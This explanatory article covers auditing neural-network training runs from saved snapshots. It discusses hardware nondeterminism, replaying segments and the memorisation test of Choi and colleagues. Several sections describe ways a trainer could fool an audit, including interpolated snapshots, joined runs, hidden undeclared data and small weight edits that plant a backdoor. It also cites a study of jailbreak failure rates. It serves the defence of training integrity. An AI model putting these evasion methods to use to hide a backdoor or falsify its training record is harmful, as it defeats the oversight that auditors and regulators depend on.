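# Stochastic gradient descent: can a training run be audited from partial observations?

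## What is a training trajectory, and what does an auditor see of it?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method of training neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. SGD sets them through a series of small corrections, tens of thousands or more for a language model. The parameters usually start at random values, and training ends with the values used in the finished model. The training trajectory is the whole sequence of values the parameters take from start to finish.

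People outside the organisation that ran the training rarely see that sequence. They may get the end point, or the end point and some copies saved earlier in the run. An auditor, meaning a person or body that checks the trainer's claims about a run, has to use those few points to infer the thousands of corrections between them.

### How SGD changes the parameters

The loss ℓ(x, θ) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on a single example x, such as a labelled picture or a stretch of text whose next word the network has to predict. The network's overall loss is the average of ℓ(x, θ) over the training data. Its gradient has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the overall loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the overall loss.

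The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents as the naive version of this idea a method that averages over every example in the dataset before each move. With a large dataset that is very slow. SGD draws a small random sample instead, the batch, and takes the batch's average gradient as an estimate of the full one. In the form found in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), with slightly different letters, the update is

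θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t), where g(t) = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(x, θ(t)), summed over the n examples x in the batch B(t).

θ(t) stands for the parameters after t updates, or steps, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training software commonly shuffles the data and splits it into batches, and one full pass through the data is an epoch. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines the length of a run as T = E·S steps, for E epochs of S steps each. Language models often train on so much text that they barely get past the first epoch. In *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a family of 16 language models built for the study of training, half of the models trained for about one and a half epochs.

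Two training runs with the same data, settings and number of steps can produce different models if they use the batches in a different order. For example, a toy network with one parameter θ predicts y as θx. Its loss is ½(θx − y)², θ starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The data are two examples, (x = 1, y = 3) and (x = 2, y = 4), and each batch holds one of them. If the example with x = 1 comes first, its gradient is −2 and θ moves to 1.2. The other example then has gradient −3.2, and θ ends at 1.52. In the opposite order, θ moves to 1.4 and ends at 1.56.

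Most large runs use a refined version of the plain update. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to compute the next update. These averages, along with counters such as the number of steps taken, make up the optimiser state. Two runs with identical parameters but different optimiser states will make different next updates, even on the same batch.

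A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of the parameters at one step. The steps between two consecutive snapshots form a segment. Some snapshots also contain the optimiser state, which matters for resuming the run from that step.

### How much a handful of snapshots leaves out

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, for 18,000 steps. They saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps, for a total of 18, not counting the starting values.

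Much denser records exist, but they also omit most steps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Gensyn trained a model on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 80,957 steps. For most of the run, each step used about 4.72 million tokens, with smaller batches at the start and larger ones at the end. Snapshots every 100 steps show about 810 of the steps, or 1%.

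Storage is one reason trainers do not save a snapshot of every step. Gensyn's model has 1.61 billion parameters at two bytes each, and the two Adam averages take another eight bytes per parameter, so a snapshot with its optimiser state occupies about 16 gigabytes. At that size, saving every step would take about 1.3 petabytes, compared with 13 terabytes for every hundredth step.

What a segment hides can be put in one line. Under plain SGD with a constant learning rate, the parameters at the two ends of a segment of k steps satisfy

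θ(t) − θ(t+k) = η [g(t) + g(t+1) + … + g(t+k−1)].

The auditor knows the left-hand side, and therefore the sum of the gradients, but not the k individual gradients. In the toy case, the gradients −2 and −3.2 add up to −5.2. A single step on an invented example, x = 1 and y = 6.2, also has gradient −5.2 and takes θ from 1 to exactly 1.52. An auditor who sees only these two values of θ cannot tell the two histories apart.

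Auditing is more feasible than it appears from the equation, because each gradient must be computed from actual examples at the current parameter values, which limits the values it can take. If the trainer also states which examples went into which step, an auditor can compute the updates those examples would have produced and compare the result with the next snapshot.

### Levels of observation

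So how much an auditor can establish depends on what they receive along with the snapshots. Outsiders to a training run may have any of the following levels of access.

| What the outsider has | What it contains | Where it is usual |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Replies of the running model through an online service; no parameters | Closed models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok |
| Final weights | The last point of the trajectory | Open-weight models, such as Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM |
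| A few snapshots | Earlier points too, but no reliable record of the batches between them | Open releases whose data order is missing or faulty |
| Snapshots with ordering metadata | The same points, and a record of which examples went into which step | Open models built for research, such as Pythia |
| Training transcript | Data, code, settings, ordering metadata and snapshots together | Auditors with privileged access; the public only in the most open releases |
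| Every gradient | The complete trajectory | Hardly anyone, the trainer included |

The table includes both open-weight and fully open models. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), both kinds of release include the final checkpoint, but only fully open releases include the training data, code and intermediate snapshots. The Olmo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are fully open, as are Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2. For Pythia, Biderman and colleagues went further and published a script that reconstructs the batch used at every step. They also released 154 snapshots of each model, which cover only about 0.1% of its 143,000 steps.

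Commercial developers as a group, however, have been disclosing less. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of what large AI developers disclose, the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. A developer that would never publish a transcript might still show it to an auditor in confidence. Choi and colleagues assume an auditor who may see the data and the weights, and whom everyone trusts to keep them secret.

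Some records do not fit the ladder because they cover every step but contain little information about each one. A log of the training loss, for example, has one number per step. Such logs are public for several of the Pythia models, though not for the two smallest, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recorded thirteen summary statistics of the gradient, the weights and the loss at every step, plus one number for each tracked layer. A forger can copy records like these. In their experiments on small networks, none of the statistical detectors they tried rated invented runs that reused genuine statistics as more suspicious than honest runs. They had to recompute parts of the training to expose the invented runs.

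### Who asks what

A hospital or bank that wants a language model adapted to its own documents will often pay another company to train it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with this customer, who has little way of knowing how the provider produced the returned model. The provider might have skipped part of each batch or calculated at lower precision to save money. It might also have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Tests of the model's general ability are a poor guide, since a model with a backdoor can score almost as well as one without. The customer wants to know whether the provider followed the declared procedure. Jia and colleagues consider the same question for a court that must decide which of two parties trained a disputed model, and Nguyen and colleagues consider it for scientists checking a colleague's result.

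A regulator may care less about the procedure than about the data. Choi and colleagues list things a regulator might want to know, including how much data the trainer used in total, whether it contained texts on writing software exploits, and whether it included the examples meant to make the model safer. The trainer can report all this, but it can also misreport it. The regulator's question is narrower than the customer's, because an auditor could settle which data went in without confirming every setting of the run. But it can be harder to answer in practice, because an auditor can look for traces of the data the trainer reported but doesn't have the data the trainer left out, and so can't test for it.

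Researchers ask when and why a model acquired some behaviour. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for such work. They found that, in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on certain tasks depended on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data, but only after about 65,000 steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills emerge, used roughly 20 snapshots from each of several open models. Researchers can date a change only to the segment between two snapshots, so wider spacing makes the date less precise. To explain why the change happened, they need more evidence, usually from a second run in which one thing is different.

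The customer and the regulator must allow for the possibility that the trainer is lying. Researchers mostly trust the published record, and the danger for them is an honest mistake. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), a study of how models retain particular training texts, leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its snapshots and recorded data order appeared not to match. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* notes a defect in the released snapshots of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Pythia is among the best-documented model families, which suggests that a record is worth checking even when nobody has a motive to falsify it.

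### Two conditions for an audit

The most direct check would be to repeat the entire run from the transcript and compare the final weights. Choi and colleagues rule this out as a routine measure because a government that did it would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The comparison would also be inconclusive, because small differences in how hardware rounds numbers give different weights even when two runs follow the same transcript. An audit therefore has to use much less computing power than the training did and allow for these rounding differences, while still meeting two conditions.

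One requirement, which Choi and colleagues call faithfulness, is that if the trainer hands over a series of snapshots that could not have come from the declared data and settings, the auditor should detect it with high probability. An honest trainer's record must also pass with high probability. Nguyen and colleagues call the first requirement soundness and the second completeness, and point out that a stricter check improves soundness but weakens completeness. Choi and colleagues concede that an efficient audit will almost certainly miss a transcript that is false about only a few examples. That may be tolerable for a regulator interested in the bulk of the data, but it is a problem for a customer who fears a backdoor because, as Donaghy and colleagues object, a few examples can be enough to plant one.

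The other condition is uniqueness, which means that only one history should fit the record. Every step of a false history can pass when the auditor recomputes it. With the invented example in the toy case, the arithmetic from 1 to 1.52 is correct, but the training it describes never took place. At full scale, the trainer could simply claim that the "random" starting values happened to be the final weights. Jia and colleagues considered only forgeries that take less computation than the original training, which is reasonable if the dispute is over who did the work. Choi and colleagues require more, because a trainer with forbidden data to hide might be willing to do a lot of computation to forge a history. Under their definition, the trainer must be unable to find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights, even given a great deal of time. Inspecting the snapshots cannot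 guarantee this by itself. The rules of the audit must restrict in advance which runs are acceptable, beginning with how the trainer chooses the starting values and the order of the data.

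## Why do two runs of the same recipe end with different weights?

Two runs of the same recipe differ partly because of random choices, which the trainer can record and repeat. But fixing the starting values and data order in advance usually isn't enough to produce the same weights, because the hardware's arithmetic also varies between runs, and an ordinary training log does not capture that variation. These arithmetic differences may start in the last digit of a number, but they can grow over thousands of steps until the two sets of weights are very different.

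### Randomness that the trainer can record

Training software uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the examples. When the examples are pictures, it often flips or crops them at random too, which is called data augmentation. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of internal units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

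The software computes these seemingly random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence. A trainer who records the seeds can therefore repeat the choices on the same equipment, but the seeds may not be enough on different equipment. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most neural network training.) Conventional data loaders, the programs that feed examples to the network, also change the batch order when the number of devices changes. The trainer can solve both problems by recording more, such as the list of examples in each batch.

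### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Near 10^8 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so it has no way to store 10^8 + 1 and rounds it back to 10^8. As a result,

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1.

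In exact arithmetic both expressions equal 1. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the terms are grouped.

Most such disagreements are far smaller and affect only the last digit or so, but they can still matter when the software rounds the result to a shorter format. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. The 32-bit sum differs slightly with the order of addition, and rounding it to 16 bits gives 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in the other.

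Training consists largely of sums like these. Every matrix multiplication adds up long lists of products, and the gradient of a batch is a sum over its examples.

### Why a GPU changes the order

A GPU is fast because it runs thousands of small calculations, called threads, at the same time. To add a long list of numbers, it splits the list into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the partial sums. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the work differently on each model to keep it busy. The same list therefore goes through a different series of roundings on each GPU model.

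The order of addition can also change between two runs on the same chip. The time a thread waits for its data depends on where the data sits in memory, and these delays affect when each thread runs. If the program adds each partial sum to the total as soon as it is ready, the order may be different in the next run.

Several other things change the rounding:

- The choice of kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Software often has several kernels for the same operation and picks one to suit the size of the data.
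- Fused operations. Donaghy and colleagues note that hardware can compute a × b + c as a single instruction, which rounds once, or as a multiplication and then an addition, which round separately. Compilers choose differently for different hardware.
- Subnormals, which are numbers extremely close to zero. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default.
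- The number of devices and the communication between them. In a large run, each device computes the gradient for its share of the batch, and the devices then add their results together. If a machine fails and the trainer continues with fewer devices, the examples fall into different groups and the rounding changes in the middle of the run.

A careful log might name the chip and give the number of devices, but it would not list the order of every addition.

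### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also returns exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware.

Training is fairly easy to make deterministic. Common training software has a deterministic mode, which avoids operations whose order can vary. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) examined cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations. No seed controls the variation in its results, so users can only turn it off, which slows training by roughly 15%. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks in deterministic mode with the same seeds, and the networks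 in each pair were identical.

But deterministic settings are of limited use to an auditor whose hardware differs from the trainer's. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings, and the runs still diverged. To get identical weights, an auditor needs the same type of hardware as the trainer, set up in the same way, unless the trainer built the software to be bitwise reproducible.

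### How a last-digit difference grows

None of this would matter much if the differences stayed in the last digit. Suppose two copies of a network train on the same batches, but their parameters differ by a small amount δ(t) at step t. Each copy subtracts its own gradient, multiplied by the learning rate η. While δ(t) is small, the two gradients differ by about H(t)δ(t), where H(t) is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss. The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Under plain SGD, the difference after the next step is therefore

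δ(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH(t)) δ(t) + r(t),

where I is the identity matrix and r(t) is the new rounding difference from that step. Kwok and colleagues derive the same recursion without r(t), because they study the effect of a single disturbance.

In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the existing difference between two runs by 1 − ηh. For the toy network that predicts y as θx, the curvature on an example is x². With η = 0.1, a step on the example with x = 1 multiplies the difference by 0.9, and a step on the example with x = 2 multiplies it by 0.6. Two copies that start a millionth apart are about half a millionth apart after both steps.

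The gap between the copies grows if the curvature is above 2/η, which is 20 in this case, because each update then overshoots so far that the copies end up further apart. The gap also grows if the curvature is negative, as it is at the top of a hill, where two balls placed close together can roll down opposite sides.

Negative curvature appears as soon as a network has more than one layer. The smallest such network has two parameters, a and b, and predicts y as abx. With one example, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². One copy starts at a = b = 0.000001 and another at a = b = −0.000001, again with η = 0.1. At first each step multiplies the distance between them by about 1.1. After 200 steps the first copy has reached a = b = 1, to four decimal places, and the second a = b = −1. The two copies had opposite weights but equal losses at every step, because ab was the same in both.

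Summers and Dinneen found the same contrast in trained image classifiers. They changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the 32-bit format allows. In linear models, which have a single layer, the changed run stayed extremely close to the original and ended with identical predictions on the test images. Adding one hidden layer made the runs diverge.

### Why the first steps matter most

Kwok and colleagues measured this sensitivity at different points in training. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. At a chosen step they copied the network, slightly disturbed the copy's weights, and trained both versions to the end on identical batches in deterministic mode, so any final difference between them came from that disturbance.

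Their main measure was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above its level at the two ends along a straight line from one set of final weights to the other. In the toy example, the loss is 0 at both ends and 0.5 at the halfway point, a = b = 0. A barrier means that the two runs have settled in different valleys of the loss.

Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier, even though the change was well below ordinary hardware noise. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly from a low value, reduced the early sensitivity but did not eliminate it. The reduction fits the recursion, in which a smaller η weakens the effect of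 curvature.

An early disturbance has more time to grow, which could explain its larger effect. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation in an earlier version of the experiment. The researchers copied a network partway through training, then gave the two copies different data orders and augmentations. ResNet-20 copies ended in the same valley if the split came after about 3% of training. Copies of the larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet picture collection, did so if the split came after about 20%. The researchers then repeated the test on ResNet-20 and another small network with a full-length run after every split. The results hardly changed, so the outcome depended on the state of the network at the split, and the number of steps left made little difference.

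The recursion explains how the distance between the two copies starts to grow, but it holds only while they are close. If it held throughout training, the distance could grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth over the course of training, and they leave open what sets the actual rate.

More training does not always make a run less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means training finished or half-finished models further on a narrower task, and found that models trained for longer beforehand were sometimes more sensitive during fine-tuning. On two of the language tasks they used with BERT, an older language model, the most-trained snapshot gave the largest barriers. A customer who pays for fine-tuning therefore cannot assume that starting from a well-trained model will give a repeatable result.

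### What changes and what stays the same

Summers and Dinneen still provide the clearest comparison of the causes. For each cause, they trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 a hundred times, varying only that cause. The networks classified about 90% of the test pictures correctly.

| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | Test pictures on which two runs disagreed, on average |
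|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random flips and crops | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Last bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one bit had almost the same effect as redrawing all the starting weights. So if a trainer records every seed but doesn't control the arithmetic, a second run with the same seeds may produce a model that differs from the first almost as much as if the seeds had changed.

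The table also shows that networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ on individual pictures. Any two networks gave different answers on about one picture in ten. On ImageNet, which has far more classes, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.10 points, but pairs of networks disagreed on about a fifth of the pictures.

The two networks in the toy example had different weights but computed the same function. Kwok and colleagues checked whether this could also explain the barriers they found. A network's internal units can change places without affecting its output, so they rearranged one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers remained. A better matching method might lower them, but the researchers think this is unlikely, and the disagreements in the table also suggest that such runs learn different functions.

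Two runs can end in the same valley with different weights. In one fine-tuning experiment, Kwok and colleagues started from a well-trained ResNet-50 and found no barriers after small disturbances. The final weights were still about 39 units apart, and making the disturbance a thousand times larger increased that distance by only about one unit. The final distance is therefore a very poor measure of the size of the disturbance.

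Two studies of early training measured different things. Summers and Dinneen measured the spread in accuracy between runs, and found it nearly as large when the variation started after 50 of 500 epochs as when it started at the beginning. Frankle and colleagues, whose ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of training, tested whether two networks lie in one valley, with no rise in error between them. Two networks can pass that test and still differ in accuracy and in individual answers.

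Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, but the same effect appears in language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the training of a public model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They used the original code, data and seed, and started from bit-identical weights, but ran the training on their own GPUs. They then gave every model the same safety training and measured how often it failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. After a correction for sampling noise, these rates had an average correlation of 0.811 between models trained from different seeds on the same data, and 0.984 between two copies of one trained model that differed only in the order of the safety examples. The two repeats differed only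 through variation in GPU arithmetic, yet they resembled each other, and the original, barely more than models from different seeds did.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model produces answers and receives scores for them, seems especially sensitive to rounding. A rounding difference can change a word in an answer, and that answer then becomes training material. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with a fixed seed and fixed data order. They changed only how the software split each batch into smaller pieces, which leaves the gradient unchanged in exact arithmetic. Across six ways of splitting the batch, the models solved between 33% and 46% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. All five repeats with the same split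 gave bit-for-bit identical results, so the differences came from rounding.

The scoring in that experiment rewarded correct solutions and ignored whether the model admitted its failures. Feng and colleagues argue that behaviour like this, which the training hardly constrains, is the most likely to vary between runs. In a test with a harmless set phrase, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs when nothing in the training determined when to use it. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, nearly every run followed the marker correctly.

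Loss curves and average scores, which training does constrain directly, are usually much more consistent, though they can differ along the way. After the one-bit change described above, one network trained by Summers and Dinneen differed from the original's accuracy by 10 percentage points after three epochs, but by only 0.12 points at the end. Runs also sometimes fail altogether. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) deliberately mixed noise into the training text of language models, and two of four runs that differed only in their seed diverged, meaning that their loss jumped and stayed high. With clean text, none of the 20 seeds diverged. A recipe therefore determines the final loss fairly reliably when the data are clean and the settings are sound.

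### What an auditor can compare

An auditor who required identical weights would reject honest trainers unless they had designed their runs to be exactly reproducible. Comparing average scores would be too lenient, because many different training histories lead to similar accuracy.

If the auditor accepted any model close enough to the original, the tolerance needed over a whole run would be so wide that almost any model would pass. In the case studied by Chang and colleagues, the auditor would have to pass a model whose responses matched the original's barely better than those of a model trained from a new seed. Such a loose comparison would probably not show whether the trainer had left out a small part of the declared data, since a single altered bit can make a run diverge just as much.

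Comparing short segments works much better. The auditor loads one of the trainer's snapshots, including the optimiser state, and recomputes the steps up to the next snapshot. Both runs start the segment from the same state, so only rounding errors made within the segment matter, and they have few steps in which to grow. If a difference grew by 1% per step, it would be multiplied by 2.7 after 100 steps, but by about 21,000 after 1,000.

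A false claim can immediately change the result by much more than rounding does. In the first toy network, taking the two examples in the wrong order moved the result from 1.52 to 1.56. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near those values are only about 10^−7 apart, so this change is several hundred thousand times larger than a last-digit rounding difference. The gap is smaller in a real network, and it closes as segments get longer. The auditor has to measure how much honest replays differ before deciding how large a difference to accept. The sensitivity of early training also suggests that trainers should save snapshots most often near the start.

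## What can an auditor learn from the snapshots without re-running anything?

Replaying a segment takes as much computation as the original steps did, so an auditor can usually replay only a few. Checking the saved parameters takes much less, so an auditor can do it for every segment, by subtracting one snapshot from the next or by running both on the same text and comparing their losses. These checks can give good evidence that most of the declared data went into the model, but they give little evidence that nothing else did.

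### What the difference between two snapshots contains

Under plain SGD with a constant learning rate η, two snapshots differ by −η times the sum of the gradients between them. If the learning rate changes between the snapshots, each gradient is multiplied by the learning rate at its step. With Adam, the difference is the sum of Adam's updates, and an auditor can't convert it back into a sum of gradients without knowing the optimiser state at every step.

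The difference between two snapshots gives only the net movement, so it doesn't show updates that cancel within the segment. Suppose the toy network that predicts y as θx has θ = 1 and η = 0.1. A step on the example (x = 1, y = 3) moves θ to 1.2. If the next step uses (x = 1, y = −0.8), the gradient is 2 and θ returns to 1. The snapshots before and after these two steps are identical, so an auditor can't tell from them that any training happened.

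A large network is unlikely to return to its starting point like this, but partial cancellation is normal because different batches move the parameters in different directions. If every step had the same length and a random direction, 1,000 steps would end only about 32 step lengths (the square root of 1,000) from the start. Real gradients point in somewhat similar directions, so real segments usually end further away.

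If no training step moves the weights farther than s, two snapshots a distance D apart are separated by at least D/s steps. The distance sets no upper limit on the number of steps, because the trainer could have taken any number of extra steps that cancelled out.

### Weight changes and the loss curve

The check that takes the least compute uses only the distance between consecutive snapshots. For each segment, the auditor computes ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖, where W_i is the i-th snapshot, and looks for a segment whose distance differs sharply from those of its neighbours. The auditor has to compare neighbours because the distance also changes in honest runs, for example when the learning rate rises or falls.

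Choi and colleagues took this check from the proof-of-learning work of Jia and colleagues and tried it on a transcript made by joining two runs. A trainer might do this to hide the second run's early data behind the innocent beginning of the first. The transcript switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth snapshot, and the distance jumped at the join.

Another test added undeclared data to a single segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data in the form of code from GitHub. Both additions produced a visible spike in the distance between snapshots. If steps pointed in random directions, 50% more steps would increase that distance by about 22%. The spike from only 5% more data suggests that the gradients from GitHub were larger than usual or pointed in more similar directions. In a similar test on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, adding one thirty-second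 more data was enough to cause a spike in the middle of training.

A trainer can avoid a spike in several ways. It can add data to every segment, which raises the whole curve so that no segment stands out. It can skip as much declared data as it secretly adds, which keeps the number of steps the same. It could also temporarily lower the learning rate without reporting it, although Choi and colleagues did not test whether this would harm the model. They also do not specify how large a deviation the auditor should treat as suspicious.

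An auditor can also check the validation loss, the average loss on examples that the trainer kept out of training. It normally changes smoothly from one snapshot to the next, so a sudden jump suggests that a snapshot doesn't belong to the run.

Unfortunately, a forger can pass both checks by inventing snapshots on the straight line between two real ones:

W = aW_B + (1 − a)W_A, with a between 0 and 1.

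Nine evenly spaced points on the line between two snapshots divide one suspicious jump into ten movements, each a tenth as long. Choi and colleagues did this with a GPT-2 run, filling the gap between the fifth snapshot and the last. They also removed any irregularity from the validation loss by carefully choosing the values of the interpolation coefficient a.

### The memorisation test

To expose snapshots like these, an auditor can check whether they carry traces of the data that the trainer claims to have used. After a network trains on an example, its loss on that example usually falls by more than its loss on similar text it has not seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with

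M(d, W) = (average loss of W on the validation examples) − (loss of W on d),

where d is one training example. The change in memorisation over segment i is

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1}).

ΔM also equals the fall in the loss on d minus the fall in the average validation loss. Suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.30 to 3.28 over one segment, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.50 to 3.40. M rises from −0.20 to −0.12, so ΔM is 0.08. M is negative because the passage is harder to predict than average, but this difficulty affects M at both snapshots, so it largely cancels in ΔM.

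One positive value proves little, since the loss on some unseen passages also falls faster than average. The auditor therefore compares many values. They choose a small fraction p, such as 10%, and find the mark below which that fraction of the validation examples' ΔM values lie. The fraction-below-quantile score, FBQ, is the share of a set of examples that fall below this mark:

FBQ(Π_i, p, W_i) = share of the examples d in Π_i whose ΔM(d, i) is below the mark,

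where Π_i is the data that the trainer claims to have used in segment i. (The formula printed in the paper has one inequality the wrong way round. This version follows its text and plots.) For the validation set D_v, the score is about p by construction. It should be much lower for examples that the trainer really used.

The same score gives an estimate of how much data the trainer may have skipped. If the trainer left out a fraction κ of the claimed examples, those examples should behave like validation examples. The score for the segment is then a mixture:

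FBQ(Π_i) = (1 − κ) × FBQ(examples used) + κ × FBQ(D_v).

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so the whole score is at least κ × FBQ(D_v). Dividing by FBQ(D_v) gives

λ = FBQ(Π_i, p, W_i) / FBQ(D_v, p, W_i) ≥ κ.

Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 of the claimed examples and sets p at 10%. If the trainer used all of them, perhaps 4 fall below the mark. FBQ is then 0.004 and λ is 0.04, so apart from sampling error the trainer skipped at most 4% of the data. If the trainer had skipped half, about 50 of the 500 skipped examples and 2 of the 500 used ones would fall below the mark, and λ would be 0.52.

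A low λ is reassuring, but a high λ does not prove that the trainer skipped anything. If the network memorises so weakly that 60 of 1,000 examples it was trained on fall below the threshold, λ is 0.6 even though the trainer skipped none of them. Choi and colleagues use a high λ as a reason to replay the segment.

The comparison also depends on the trainer not having secretly trained on the validation examples or picked them to suit the result. In their scheme, a hash of the dataset determines the data order, and the last examples in that order become the validation set.

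### What the memorisation test caught

Choi and colleagues tested the method on the GPT-2 run described earlier. On average, each segment's data had its highest memorisation score at the snapshot immediately after that segment, and the score then declined gradually. The pattern disappeared when they assigned the data to segments in a different random order. The pattern also appeared in a run that passed over the data twice, in a new order each time.

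They then examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models. It was still clear near the end of training in the largest model, but had almost disappeared by the last 18 snapshots in the smallest. Choi and colleagues link this kind of weakening to the falling learning rate.

The test needs only a small sample of the data, such as 1% of a GPT-2 segment, or about 4.9 million tokens. In larger models, even 0.1% was enough to show the pattern. The auditor computes four sets of losses, each on 1% of the data: two on the claimed examples, one for each neighbouring snapshot; one on validation examples; and one on training examples from the whole run, to test the claimed data order. Computing a loss takes about a third of the computation needed to train on the same example, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the computation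 used for training, not including any replay.

With this 1% sample, the memorisation test detected the interpolated snapshots because they showed no peak for the data that supposedly produced them. This was true for both GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. A forger could try to create the missing peak by training each invented snapshot briefly on the claimed data. Choi and colleagues suggest that this extra training might show up in the weight changes, but they report no experiment testing this.

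Besides the jump in distance, the joined runs showed a break in memory. A snapshot from an honest run retains some memory of earlier segments as well as the latest one. After the join, memory of the earlier segments stopped abruptly because the second model had never trained on that sequence of data.

To test for skipped data, Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment and compared λ with its value after honest training. Over 20 random seeds, λ consistently distinguished the honest segment from even the 5% omission. It also gave a tight bound in honest runs of the two larger Pythia models, but not in the smallest one, so a high value there would be weak evidence of dishonesty. In the one-billion-parameter model, λ was only about 0.05 when the snapshots were 5,000 steps apart, so an auditor could still notice large omissions with fairly sparse snapshots.

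### What the cheap checks miss

The memorisation test works only on declared data. In the experiments with undeclared data, its results did not differ between the honest and altered segments, even when the trainer had added 50% more text. The weight change gave some warning, and replaying the segment confirmed the addition. But a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected, because it might not cause a noticeable spike in the weight change and the auditor might not replay those segments.

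A regulator could therefore use the checks to confirm that the declared safety examples were part of the training, provided there were enough of them to sample, but not to rule out undeclared texts. Similarly, a publisher could not use them to rule out training on a copyrighted book that the trainer had left out of the declared data.

A trainer can also edit the weights directly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect edits that move the weights only slightly, and such edits can be enough to create a backdoor. In their 2026 comparison, Su and colleagues also found that targeted changes to the training could get past the memorisation test in at least one setting.

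### Later evidence on memorisation

The experiments by Choi and colleagues date from 2023 and used models of up to one billion parameters. Three 2025 studies examine the same effect for other purposes. They support the idea that recent data leaves a measurable trace and help explain when the trace is weak, but they don't test λ against a trainer who skips data.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one party built a model from another party's. The researchers measured the probability the suspect model assigned to each of a set of examples from the original training run, then correlated these probabilities with the examples' positions in the run. If the trainer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation.

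The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models gave higher probability to data from later in the original run, and this pattern usually survived further training by someone else. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The effect therefore extends to models well above one billion parameters.

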